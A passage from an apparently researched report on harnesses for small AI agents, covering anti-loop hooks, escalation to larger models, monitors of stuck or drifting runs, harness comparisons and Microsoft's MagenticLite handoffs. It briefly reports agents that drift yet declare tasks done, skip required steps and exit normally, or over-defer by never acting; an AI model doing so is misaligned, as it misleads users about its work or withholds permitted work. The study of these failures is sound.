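- The harness offered only the tools that the procedure needed.
- A hook stopped Gemma from sending the same message twice.

The hook, in a file named `anti_loop_hook.py`, runs before each tool call. In shortened form, it works like this:

```python
if tool == "send_message":
    if previous_message.get(recipient) == message:
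        deny("Already sent. Go to the next step or finish.")
```

If the text and recipient match an earlier message, the harness refuses the call and tells the model to move on.

The hook would let a reworded duplicate through, and it would also block a repeat that the user wanted, which would be a false deferral. The simple rule is still enough for this task because an agent rarely has a good reason to send a manager the same text twice.

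With all three changes, Gemma's accuracy rose to 98.3%, its cost per run fell from 3.9 to 1.7 cents, and its time fell from 77 to 33 seconds. Its one-point lead over Gemini means little on only 60 test tasks. The study reports only the combined effect, so the hook's contribution is unknown. In earlier experiments, blocking repeated calls reduced loops without helping a small model complete more tasks, so the plan and the shorter tool list may account for most of the improvement.

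The adapted agent still got about one run in 60 wrong, which by the earlier calculation is too often to let it make payments without asking. The study's automatic checks compare the result with a known answer, so they do not test whether the agent would stop and ask about an ambiguous request. A fixed plan might make the agent less likely to ask, unless the plan includes that step.

### Where adaptation stops helping

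Adaptation worked best when a task followed the same procedure every time. Yang and colleagues measured how much the procedure varied by comparing the order of tool calls in different runs of the same task. Across the seven tasks, accuracy with the adapted harness tended to be lower when the procedure varied more, with a rank correlation of −0.96 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering).

Because the seven tasks also differ in other ways, the researchers built versions of the attendance and budget tasks that mixed more or fewer procedures. Accuracy fell from 89.1% with the least diverse mix to 68.0% with the most diverse. A company that processes the same form every day can therefore expect much more from this method than a person who asks one agent to book hotels, edit spreadsheets and tidy files. Keeping several specialised harnesses and choosing among them for each request might help,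 but the researchers leave this to future work.

Ministral, the weakest model, improved by only 15.5 points on average, with no gain on four tasks, while Gemma improved by 48.8 and Qwen3-Coder by 47.9. A harness can supply a procedure, but the model still has to read web pages, write working code and keep track of long results. The study tested only three models, each from a different family, so it can't show how much of this difference is due to size.

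The adaptations also did not fully transfer from one small model to another. Qwen3-Coder sometimes wrote tool calls in XML when the harness expected JSON, while Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tools. For the website tests, Gemma's harness gained a hook that required the tests to run successfully, but Ministral's gained new editing tools. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers need to repeat the search whenever they change the small model.

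Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, instead aim for a harness that developers can build once from training failures, freeze and reuse with other models. They restrict this approach to deterministic environments, where the same action always has the same effect; live websites and desktops are less predictable. Rules about a deterministic environment can help any model that works in it, but a fix for one model's habits may be useless to another.

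No successful adaptation in the Carnegie Mellon study created sub-agents. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to track and coordinate them, or that Gemini designed them badly. The *EFFGEN* results fit the first explanation. That harness scores each request for complexity and splits the complex ones into subtasks. This improved a 32-billion-parameter model's results by 7.9% and a 1.5-billion one's by only 3.6%. Developers can also train small models to delegate, as the case reports show.

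### Whether the search beats repeated attempts

Searching for a better harness takes many runs, and using those runs for extra attempts at the tasks might work just as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

When the benchmark's tests were unavailable, the original harness averaged 68.2%. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best raised the average to 72.3%, while five rounds of harness search gave 67.4%. The researchers then ran the search with access to the tests on one set of tasks and measured the result on another. The average was 63.2% both before and after the search, and GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the three models, fell from 54.4% to 53.0%.

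Yang and colleagues tested their harnesses on new tasks, so their gains do not come simply from fitting the test set. But they did not compare the harnesses with repeated attempts at equal cost, which might have produced some of the same improvement.

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Terminal-Bench tasks vary widely, and the starting harness, a single command-line tool, was enough for most of the tasks the models could solve. The business tasks were repetitive and came with large sets of tools, so searching for a better harness could help more. Repeated attempts also can't help once an agent has sent its replies to managers, but a better harness can improve the first attempt.

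### Passing hard steps to a larger model

A harness can also leave a small model's weaknesses alone and call a larger model when a step looks too hard. Everything then depends on the trigger. If it fires too often, the savings disappear, and if it misses a failing step, the small model carries on with a false action. (A deployed system described later avoids the problem by assigning each type of call to a model in advance.)

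Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, propose choosing a model for every screen action. Their router first estimates difficulty by comparing the area around the intended click, and the description of the action, with stored examples of hard targets. It then asks the small model for the action and calculates a confidence score:

confidence = 1 + *ℓ* / 3,

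where *ℓ* is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model assigned to its output tokens. A model that was certain of every token would score 1. The router accepts the action if the score reaches a threshold, which rises from 0.80 for the easiest actions to 0.92 for the hardest. Otherwise the larger model takes over. Any action that a separate safety check flags as risky goes straight to the larger model.

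Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this score can hide uncertainty about the coordinates, because it is an average and most tokens in a click command are fixed formatting. Suppose a model gives 24 of a command's 30 tokens a probability of 1, but gives each of the six coordinate digits a probability of only one in three. The score is still 0.93, above the strictest threshold. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) bases its measure on the coordinates and accounts for each digit's place, since an error in the hundreds digit moves the click much further than an error in the units digit.

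The paper's main projections are savings of 52% to 78%, with accuracy within about 2 points of the larger model's. The researchers did not run the router on computer-use tasks. They instead combined published accuracies on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of clicking the right spot in professional software, with escalation rates from 20 turns of text-only agent work. The small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gets 29.0% of these clicks right, and the 72-billion-parameter version gets 43.6%.

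The projected accuracies don't follow from these numbers. The paper's formula averages the two models' accuracies, weighted by how often each one acts. It gives 34.1% with 35% of clicks escalated and 30.5% with 10% escalated, but the paper reports 42.1% and 42.8%. A perfect trigger would beat the weighted average, but each escalated click can add at most one correct answer, so escalating 10% of clicks could raise accuracy from 29.0% to at most 39.0% unless the small model itself improved. The researchers expect memories of earlier sessions to improve it, but they have not tested this for screen actions.

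They also don't report a rate of missed escalations, but a minimum can be calculated from their inputs. The small model gets 71% of the clicks wrong. If 35% of clicks go to the larger model, at least 36% of all clicks are errors that stay with the small model, or about half of its mistakes.

### How well confidence identifies wrong clicks

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the kind of signal the router relies on separates wrong clicks from right ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, a measure based on the probability of the model's whole output rated a randomly chosen wrong click as riskier than a randomly chosen right one 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the result supports the idea of a trigger based on confidence. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model specialised in operating screens, the same measure reached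 78%. The ranking of different measures was fairly stable across datasets but less so across models, so developers should retest a trigger whenever they replace the small model.

In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) tested actual escalation on single clicks. They asked a small model for the same click ten times and measured how widely its answers scattered across the screen. If the scatter exceeded a threshold, Gemini 3 Pro made the click instead. The small model Holo1.5-7B got 52.4% right alone and Gemini got 53.3%, but together they reached 58.7%. They could do better together because they made different mistakes.

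Many wrong clicks still got through. In the best result, the threshold guaranteed with 95% confidence that no more than 34% of accepted clicks would be wrong. For another small model, GTA1-7B, no threshold could guarantee even a 42% limit, because some of its wrong clicks were as tightly clustered as its right ones. A trigger like this can raise average accuracy, but it is too weak to decide whether a payment needs the user's approval.

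### Step-level escalation

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation on whole tasks. Its harness checks whether the agent is stuck and repeating itself, or has drifted from the goal while each step still looks sensible. An agent that has drifted may then declare the task done.

Two classifiers, each with 149 million parameters, monitor the run. Both take the text of the small model's latest reasoning and actions, up to six steps, but no screenshots. The Stuck Monitor estimates whether the agent has stopped making progress. If its score is high enough, the larger model chooses the next action. The Milestone Monitor also takes the task description and identifies steps that complete a meaningful part of the work. At each one, a larger model compares screenshots from before and after. The small model continues if the work is on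 track; otherwise, the larger model takes over. The harness rewrites the small model's recent history in the larger model's format, so the larger model can continue from the same point.

On OSWorld's desktop tasks, two 8-billion-parameter models came close to the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, the larger model:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Tasks that used the larger model | Steps taken by the larger model |
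|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 30.8% | $0.018 | 0% | 0% |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 48.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 59.3% | $0.078 | 66.9% | 62.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | 100% | 100% |

The weaker small model ended with slightly higher accuracy because it handed more of the work to the larger model. In effect, accuracy depended on which larger model was used, while the small model determined the cost. On WebArena, gpt-oss-20b with GPT-5.2 solved 57.8% of tasks for $0.21 each, with GPT-5.2 taking two-thirds of the steps. GPT-5.2 alone solved 60.1% for $0.34 each.

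The timing of the checks also mattered. When the harness triggered checks at fixed intervals instead, EvoCUA-8B with Kimi solved 55.1% of the OSWorld tasks at a higher cost of about $0.07.

The Stuck Monitor was more accurate than the Milestone Monitor on held-out steps from EvoCUA-8B's runs. It detected 92.0% of the stuck steps, and 91.0% of its alarms were correct. The Milestone Monitor detected only 64.9% of the milestones, so it missed about a third of the points where a check might have caught the agent drifting. Only 59.4% of its alarms were correct.

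These rates measure agreement with labels from GPT-5.2, excluding steps on which GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent answers. They don't measure how many failing tasks never reached the larger model, but the OSWorld results give a rough minimum. EvoCUA-8B alone fails 56.7% of tasks, but only 48.2% of tasks used the larger model. Even if EvoCUA-8B would have failed all the tasks that used the larger model, about 15% of its failures would never have reached that model.

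### A retest and a newer trigger

A useful trigger should do better than sending the same share of tasks to the larger model at random. Based on the scores in the table, sending a random 48.2% of the tasks to Kimi would give an overall success rate of about 51.4%, so the monitors' 58.2% is a clear improvement.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit when they retested the published monitors with EvoCUA-8B and Claude Opus 5 in *LEASH*. The pair solved 58.4% of tasks and escalated 49.6%. The same calculation gives 57.5% for random escalation, only 0.9 points lower. *LEASH* tests a competing method and uses a different larger model, so its result doesn't overturn the original one, but it does suggest that developers should compare any trigger with random escalation on their own pair of models.

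In *LEASH*, the harness compares the small model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it works, with states stored from earlier successes and failures. If the current state is closer to the failures, the harness hands the task to Opus, either before the first action or after any later one. Opus then keeps control until the task ends.

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model slightly above the size range used here, *LEASH* solved 73.7% of tasks at $0.41 each. Opus alone solved 72.9% at $0.51 each, a difference of two tasks out of 262. Random escalation at the same rate solved 61.7%, so the choice of which tasks to escalate mattered. The timing of the handoff also mattered for the tasks most prone to escalation. *LEASH* solved 64.6% of these, compared with 60.4% with shuffled timing.

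The trigger produced only part of the improvement. After a handoff, the small model keeps monitoring Opus and can make it reconsider an action. Adding this step raised success from 67.9% to 73.7%.

*LEASH* still missed some failures. It escalated 168 of the 262 tasks, and the reported results imply that the small model failed 23 of the 94 it kept, though Opus might have failed some of those too. The signal during a run was also weak. In tests on two other models, it ranked a failing step as riskier than a successful one only 58% to 61% of the time.

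Escalation also gives up some of the privacy that leads people to choose a local model. Screenshots from tasks that use the larger model leave the machine unless the user can run that model too. In Wei and colleagues' tests, about half to three-quarters of tasks used the larger model at least once. *LEASH* calls Opus on every task, even those it never escalates, because Opus divides the work into subgoals and checks each one. That supervision alone cost about 14 cents per task.

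## Experiments that run the same model under different harnesses

The Carnegie Mellon search tuned each harness to one model, but most people choose an existing harness and run a model in it. Several 2026 studies keep the model and tasks fixed and change only the harness. Most test coding agents that work through a terminal, and few include small models.

### One task, seven harnesses

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the same task in a private GitHub repository. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. After each run, a script checked the repository for the branch, patch and pull request, and compared the reported file count with the true one.

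The researchers tested seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination. They ran five of the harnesses in two configurations, one with only a command line and one with GitHub's MCP server attached. The other two, pi and Tau, are deliberately minimal and don't support MCP. The table shows how many input tokens the small model, Qwen3.6 27B, used in one run of each configuration.

| Harness | Command line only | With GitHub's MCP server |
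|---|---|---|
| Tau | 17,416 | Not supported |
| pi | 25,548 | Not supported |
| opencode | 66,448 (passed 3 of 4 checks) | 111,826 |
| Codex | 83,247 | 2,418,828 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 66,320 |
| Claude Code | 94,572 (passed 1 of 4 checks) | 188,183 |
| qwen-code | 306,490 | 397,922 |

The model finished the task under every harness, but its token use varied by a factor of 139. The run that used the most tokens was under Codex with the MCP server, where the model made 108 tool calls and repeated itself many times before finishing. The factor of 139 reflects differences in interface as well as harness. Among successful runs that used only the command line, token use still varied by a factor of about 18. Across repeated runs of the same configuration, it typically varied by a factor of 1.5 and never by more than 5.4, so chance probably doesn't explain either gap.

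The effect on reliability is less clear. The model completed the task in 10 of the 12 configurations. With Claude Code's command line, it abandoned the work after finding the issue. With opencode's, it made the change and opened the pull request but skipped the closing report. The study's totals, including repeat runs, imply that these two pairings succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, while the same model succeeded in 19 of 20 command-line attempts under the other five harnesses. This large difference comes from a single task, and the comparison singles out these two pairings only because they failed.

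The one failure in those 20 attempts happened under Tau. The model opened a pull request and reported the correct file count, but it never created the required branch or applied the patch. It then exited normally.

GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the task in 11 of its 12 configurations but failed all four attempts under qwen-code with the MCP server. No other configuration in the study failed every attempt.

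Failed runs used about twice as many tokens as successful ones. Siraj and Barbati's efficiency formula assumes that a failed attempt uses as many tokens as a successful one, so it may overstate the efficiency of models that fail often.

In a preliminary experiment, the study also found that telling the agent which interface to use had little effect on which tools it selected. With the MCP server attached, only 6 of 21 runs used the MCP tools exclusively. Removing the alternatives worked better. All 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls then used only the command line, and 11 of 17 MCP runs used only MCP tools.

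### A harness error that looked like an agent failure

In one configuration, the researchers' mistake in a settings file made the harness send the MCP server the name of a credential instead of the credential itself, so GitHub refused every call. The agent called MCP tools, completed part of the task and stopped. Its token use and score looked like those of an ordinary failure.

The agent's closing message named the faulty variable, but the scoring script didn't use it. After the researchers fixed the setting, the agent completed the task in all three attempts. Counting the original run as a failure would have raised the share of MCP spending that went to failed runs from 12.9% to over 40%.

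The agent made a useful handoff by stopping and reporting why it was blocked. A grader that checks only the final state scores such a run the same as one where the agent gave up.

### What tool schemas cost

The harness resends the tool schemas with the rest of the prompt at every step. Codex, qwen-code, Claude Code and opencode all sent the full schemas of GitHub's 44 tools with each request. Claude Code also sent the schemas of 30 other tools, for a total of 74.

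Hermes sent only seven schemas. One of its tools lists and describes the available GitHub tools, and another calls a GitHub tool by name. The model could therefore use the same 44 tools, but it received descriptions of them only when it called the listing tool.

With the MCP server attached, successful runs used a median of 70,836 tokens under Hermes and 216,986 under the other four harnesses. Hermes fetched schemas on demand, but this may explain only part of the gap, because Hermes also used fewer tokens than opencode, qwen-code and Claude Code when no harness had the MCP server. In the 13 cases where the same model and harness completed the task with both MCP and the command line, the median ratio of MCP to command-line tokens was 0.93, with a range from 0.43 to 29. Alier Forment and colleagues therefore treat on-demand fetching as an explanation worth testing, since only one of their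 harnesses used it.

The savings are easier to see with a larger set of tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a system at PayPal with about 2,000 tools. The tools' schemas took up 140,200 tokens, 70% of a 200,000-token context window, before the user typed anything. A search tool reduced this to 1,300 tokens, plus about 2,500 for each search, and a typical search took less than half a second. In the terminal agent that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, loading MCP schemas on demand cut their share of the context from 40% to under 5%.

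A small model with a 32,000-token window could not load PayPal's full tool list. But fetching schemas on demand makes tool selection harder in one respect, because the model has to recognize that it needs a tool it can't yet see. Qwen3.6 27B did this in Hermes, though only on a task that clearly called for GitHub tools.

A harness's own instructions and tools also add to token use. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the fixed text that three harnesses send at every step: 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers the model only a command line. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three, and it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104.

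### How much the harness changes success

The best evidence on small models comes from *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026), which tested three models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The models were Devstral-Small (24 billion parameters), GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion) and Qwen3-Coder-Next (80 billion). Qwen3-Coder-Next is above this report's size range, although it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

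| Harness | Devstral-Small | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54 | 42 | 63 |
| OpenCode | 44 | 51 | 61 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 49 | 57 |
| SWE-agent | 31 | 51 | 22 |
| AutoCodeRover | 27 | 28 | 19 |
| Agentless | 17 | 23 | 39 |

The same model could solve up to 44 more tasks in one harness than in another, and no harness was best for all three models. SWE-agent was tied for the best harness for GLM-4.7-Flash but was nearly the worst for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Devstral-Small did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers helped develop the model.

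The harness also affected how runs failed. Devstral-Small stalled, looped or ran out of budget in 50% of its failed runs in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 7% in OpenHands. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figure was 95% in SWE-agent and 32% in OpenHands. A developer who tested a model in only one harness could easily conclude that the model itself was prone to loops. Two Claude models classified the failures and initially agreed on 71% of them, so small differences between categories mean little.

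In 13 of the 18 pairings, the small-model agent solved fewer tasks and used more tokens per solved task than both Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 in OpenHands. The figures for the two larger models are estimates from public records.

Zhao and colleagues ran each pairing only once per task, and they adjusted some harnesses' limits during the study to stop very long runs. Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness to test how much of the difference between harnesses could be due to chance. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. They estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points 80% of the time.

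On that larger set, most of the differences between harnesses were small. The clearest exception was a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 78.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent but 70.1% in OpenCode. The likely cause is that OpenCode ended the run when a reply reached the maximum length, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode ended 34 runs this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the length limit and rerunning the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076).

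The two studies are compatible if a given model performs about equally well in most harnesses and badly in a few. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved between 57 and 63 tasks in its three best harnesses, and between 19 and 39 in the others. A developer therefore has more to gain from avoiding a bad pairing of model and harness than from searching for the best one.

Tests on everyday tasks show a similar pattern. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average success ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. A single model's score could vary more between harnesses. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, for example, scored 56.0% in one and 38.1% in another. *ShellBench* leaves smaller open models for a later study.

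It is also unclear whether weaker models depend more on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. Lower-scoring models varied more between harnesses on one measure of success (a rank correlation of −0.73), but a model's score had little relationship to how much its share of tasks with full credit varied (+0.16).

### How the harness returns control to the model

After a tool call, the harness has to give the model a result it can act on. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in runs of five large models. The model started the repair itself in 180 of 192 sampled errors, and the outcome usually depended on whether the harness had returned the error in a form the model could use.

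Their runs contain three examples of harness rules that decided how a run ended:

- OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and 48 of them involved Kimi K3 calling an edit tool without a required argument. Only one of the 55 earned any credit.
- PI sets no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs, the agent's last command never finished, so the model never got control back.
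- openJiuwen asks the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn some credit.

The OpenHands rule prevented endless loops, but in one task Kimi had finished its design and was stuck only on the malformed call. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. An error message naming the missing argument might have helped more than ending the run, especially for small models, which also produce malformed calls.

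Changing the harness can also reduce false actions while increasing false deferrals. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared GLM, a large Chinese model, in two harnesses, ZCode and Inspect. On one group of cases, moving from ZCode to Inspect cut the rate of acting too early from 66% to 29%, but raised the rate of never acting from 1% to 37%. The total failure rate barely changed, so comparing success rates alone would have missed the difference. But Inspect would be much safer for a user whose agent can make payments.

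### Which parts of a harness help

Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which feature makes the difference. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested it on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild an entire program. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
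|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of the history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

A planning tool gave small gains, and instructions that the model could load when needed helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. General-purpose sub-agents, such as one for design and one for testing, lowered both models' scores. Some of these differences are small enough to be partly due to chance, but the main effects were in the same direction for both models.

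Both of these models are large, so the experiment does not show which components help small ones. The study's other experiment compared mini-SWE-agent with the more complex OpenCode using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, none of which count as small here. In bug repair, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, however, only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Weak models may need more help but be unable to use a complicated harness. This fits the Carnegie Mellon finding that no successful adaptation for a small model created sub-agents.

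The effect of compression probably depends on the size of the model's context window. Compression cut prompt tokens by 54% and 77% in these tests, but it may have removed details that the agent needed later. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a different method with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The harness shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when work stalled. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a window that short, an agent is likely to run out of space without compression, and many people who run a model on their own machine face the same limit.

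### Telling the agent to stop and report

Stronger models might work out good procedures themselves and so need less organization from the harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score combines progress through the levels with efficiency relative to human players.

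The basic agent's instructions told it to keep working until it completed the task. A second version told it to continue only while confident and, if it met a problem or was unsure, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action". A script answered these reports, which no person read, by reminding the agent of the goal and telling it to carry on.

A third version also took away the model's decision to reset the game after losing. The game's description already told the agent to do this, but now a script did it. The fourth agent's harness, designed for ARC-AGI-3, organized the agent's observations and required it to keep a written account of how the game worked.

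| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Stop and report | With scripted resets | Specialized harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Stopping to report helped even though the reply contained no new information. The same instruction raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes but made little consistent difference on command-line tasks. The scripted reset closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialized harness. A rule worked better when the harness carried it out than when the prompt stated it, as with the choice of interface in the GitHub task.

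Stopping to report raised the cost of the ARC-AGI-3 runs by 2% to 52%. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialized harness cost more than four times as much as the stop-and-report version, so some of the gains may come from extra computation instead of better organization. The specialized harness's lead over the stop-and-report version narrowed from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. This suggests that small models could gain even more from supplied procedures, but Rodionov tested no small models.

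### From the command line to the screen

Few studies run the same computer-use model under different harnesses. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) made an early comparison, testing agents on 240 freelance projects such as product designs and animations. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of them to a professional standard in a command-line harness and 0.8% in a computer-use harness. The difference is about two projects, which is weak evidence that either harness is better. Much stronger agents have since overtaken the ones tested.

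Newer comparisons don't show a general advantage for the command line. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, built 440 desktop tasks that an agent could attempt through either interface. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line result rose to 69.3% after the researchers added ready-made commands for missing operations. They used the benchmark's own checks to decide what to add, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same Gemini Flash models the same operations through a screen or through text commands, and the scores differed by at most four points.

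Speed differs more. On 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a command-line agent averaged 141 seconds per task, while two screen agents averaged 288 and 622.

Many computer-use agents now combine the command line with the screen, which makes the coding results more relevant to them. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), command-line operations made up 40.7% of the agent's actions on desktop tasks and appeared in 92% of the tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model in *HybridCUA* (2026) used the command line for 84% of its steps on operating-system tasks, but the screen for 74% of its steps in Chrome.

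Problems with cut-off replies, hanging commands and long tool lists arise in the exchange between model and harness, so they probably affect screen agents too. The success rates are less likely to carry over. A coding agent can run tests and undo its changes, while an agent on a live website may misread the page, click the wrong place or submit a form it can't take back. Screenshots also take up more of a small model's context window than text output does, so the best harness for a coding task may be a poor choice for a browser.

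## Case reports of small models that delegate to each other

None of the successful harnesses in the Carnegie Mellon search had a small model delegate to sub-agents, but that search did not change the models' parameters. Microsoft instead trained two small models to work as a pair and built a harness for them, releasing the system as MagenticLite in May 2026. Nearly all the evidence about MagenticLite comes from its developers. They explain how its handoffs work and measure the browser model's success in detail, but they report little data on the handoffs.

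### How MagenticLite divides the work

MagenticLite is an experimental application that works in a browser and in folders that the user shares with it. According to Microsoft Research, it uses two models. MagenticBrain, the orchestrator, has 14 billion parameters and plans the task, runs commands, writes code, and searches and edits files. Fara1.5 operates the browser. It comes in sizes of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Microsoft recommends the 9-billion version for most uses.

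The harness plans one step at a time, so it can change the plan when a step has an unexpected result. It also shortens each model's context by summarizing older exchanges and leaving out whatever the current step doesn't need. Before a risky action, whether a click in the browser or a piece of code, it pauses until the user approves. The browser and the code run in a virtual machine, which separates them from the rest of the user's computer.

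MagenticBrain needs this trimming because its context window holds only about 32,000 tokens, including the tool schemas and the history. As with the summaries in Codex, the harness may drop an instruction or result that the model will need later.

The two models also receive different information. Fara1.5 works from the latest three screenshots, the page's address, and a record of its own earlier thoughts and actions. MagenticBrain takes only text, so it can't look at a web page to check what Fara1.5 reports about it.

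### One delegation, out and back

Behl, Shi and Mozannar, in *MagenticLite*, a recorded talk, demonstrate the system on a single job. The user shares a folder of notes from Microsoft's last Build conference and asks for a document on what has changed, to help prepare for the next one. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. MagenticBrain reads the notes and makes a to-do list.
2. The new information is on the web, so MagenticBrain hands the search to Fara1.5 and waits.
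3. Fara1.5 opens the browser and gathers the information.
4. The result goes back to MagenticBrain, which resumes and writes the document.

The user then asks the agent to email the document to a colleague. This time the agent reaches a login page and passes control of the browser to the user, who logs in. The agent then writes the email.

MagenticBrain may leave out something from the notes that Fara1.5 needs for its search, and it then has to work from a written result that may be incomplete or wrong. The demonstration shows that the whole sequence can succeed, but it is one run that the builders chose to present, so it doesn't show how often the sequence fails.

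### How MagenticBrain learned to hand over

Microsoft trained Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, on recorded runs of agent work. Some of these were delegation traces, in which the orchestrator identifies a subtask that needs a browser, sends a structured request to the browser model, waits for the result and continues with the task.

The rest of the mixture included tool calls, file management and work in a terminal, where the best next step may be a few lines of code instead of a tool call. Behl and colleagues say that this mixture taught the model when to use a tool and when to write code. Variety probably matters for delegation too, because an orchestrator trained only on delegation traces might delegate everything, just as Goedel-Prover called functions almost every time after a little training on agent data.

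Microsoft also trained MagenticBrain inside the MagenticLite harness, with the same tool schemas it uses in operation. According to *MagenticBrain-14B*, the model's page in Microsoft's online catalogue, the developers converted JSON and XML tool calls from different data sets to shared formats. This guards against the kind of format mismatch that made Phi-4 Mini look unusable in the earlier tests.

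However, the model's trained behavior fits one harness. In the model card, Microsoft tells developers who use another harness that they must declare the tools, read and run the calls, and recognize the termination signal themselves. It also recommends requiring a person's confirmation for irreversible calls. Someone who downloads only the model therefore gets the trained handoffs without MagenticLite's checks on them.

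MagenticBrain signals that it has finished a task by calling `submit`. According to the model card, the developers removed every training sample that ended on a different tool call, because such samples could teach the model to loop endlessly. For example, a sample that ends on a file search stops without a `submit` call. After training on enough of these samples, the model might learn to follow each result with another call and never submit.

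The developers also switched off the model's written reasoning by default, partly because it encouraged looping on long tasks. In the card, they warn against always choosing the most probable token, which causes endless repetition in this family of models. That setting made some agents in the earlier OSWorld tests more consistent from run to run, but MagenticBrain users can't safely use it, so they should expect some variation between runs.

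Learning to send a signal is different from learning when the task is done. In the card's example code, `submit` takes no arguments, so a model would send the same call whether it had finished or given up, and could explain why only in the accompanying text. A harness could help by requiring a status, such as "complete" or "blocked", and a reason.

It is also unclear how well MagenticBrain delegates. The launch post, talk, model card and catalogue page give no score for delegation. Behl and colleagues say the model competes with much larger ones but give no figures. Microsoft Research built realistic test scenarios to guide development but published no results from them. According to the model card, the developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, only for terminal work. They are still exploring using this method to improve delegation,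 according to the catalogue page.

A useful test would mix tasks that need a browser with similar tasks that the orchestrator could do from files. It would count how often the orchestrator failed to delegate and how often it delegated needlessly. It would also have to check what happened after each handoff, since an orchestrator can delegate at the right time and still pass on only half the request.

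### Fara-7B stops at every critical point

Microsoft has published more about the handoff from the browser model to the user. Its first version, Fara-7B, came out in November 2025, and its developers trained it never to pass a critical point. They defined such a point as a binding transaction or agreement that needs the user's permission to do any of the following:

- use personal or sensitive information to complete a transaction
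- communicate as a person would, for example by sending an email or applying for a job
- do something that is hard to reverse

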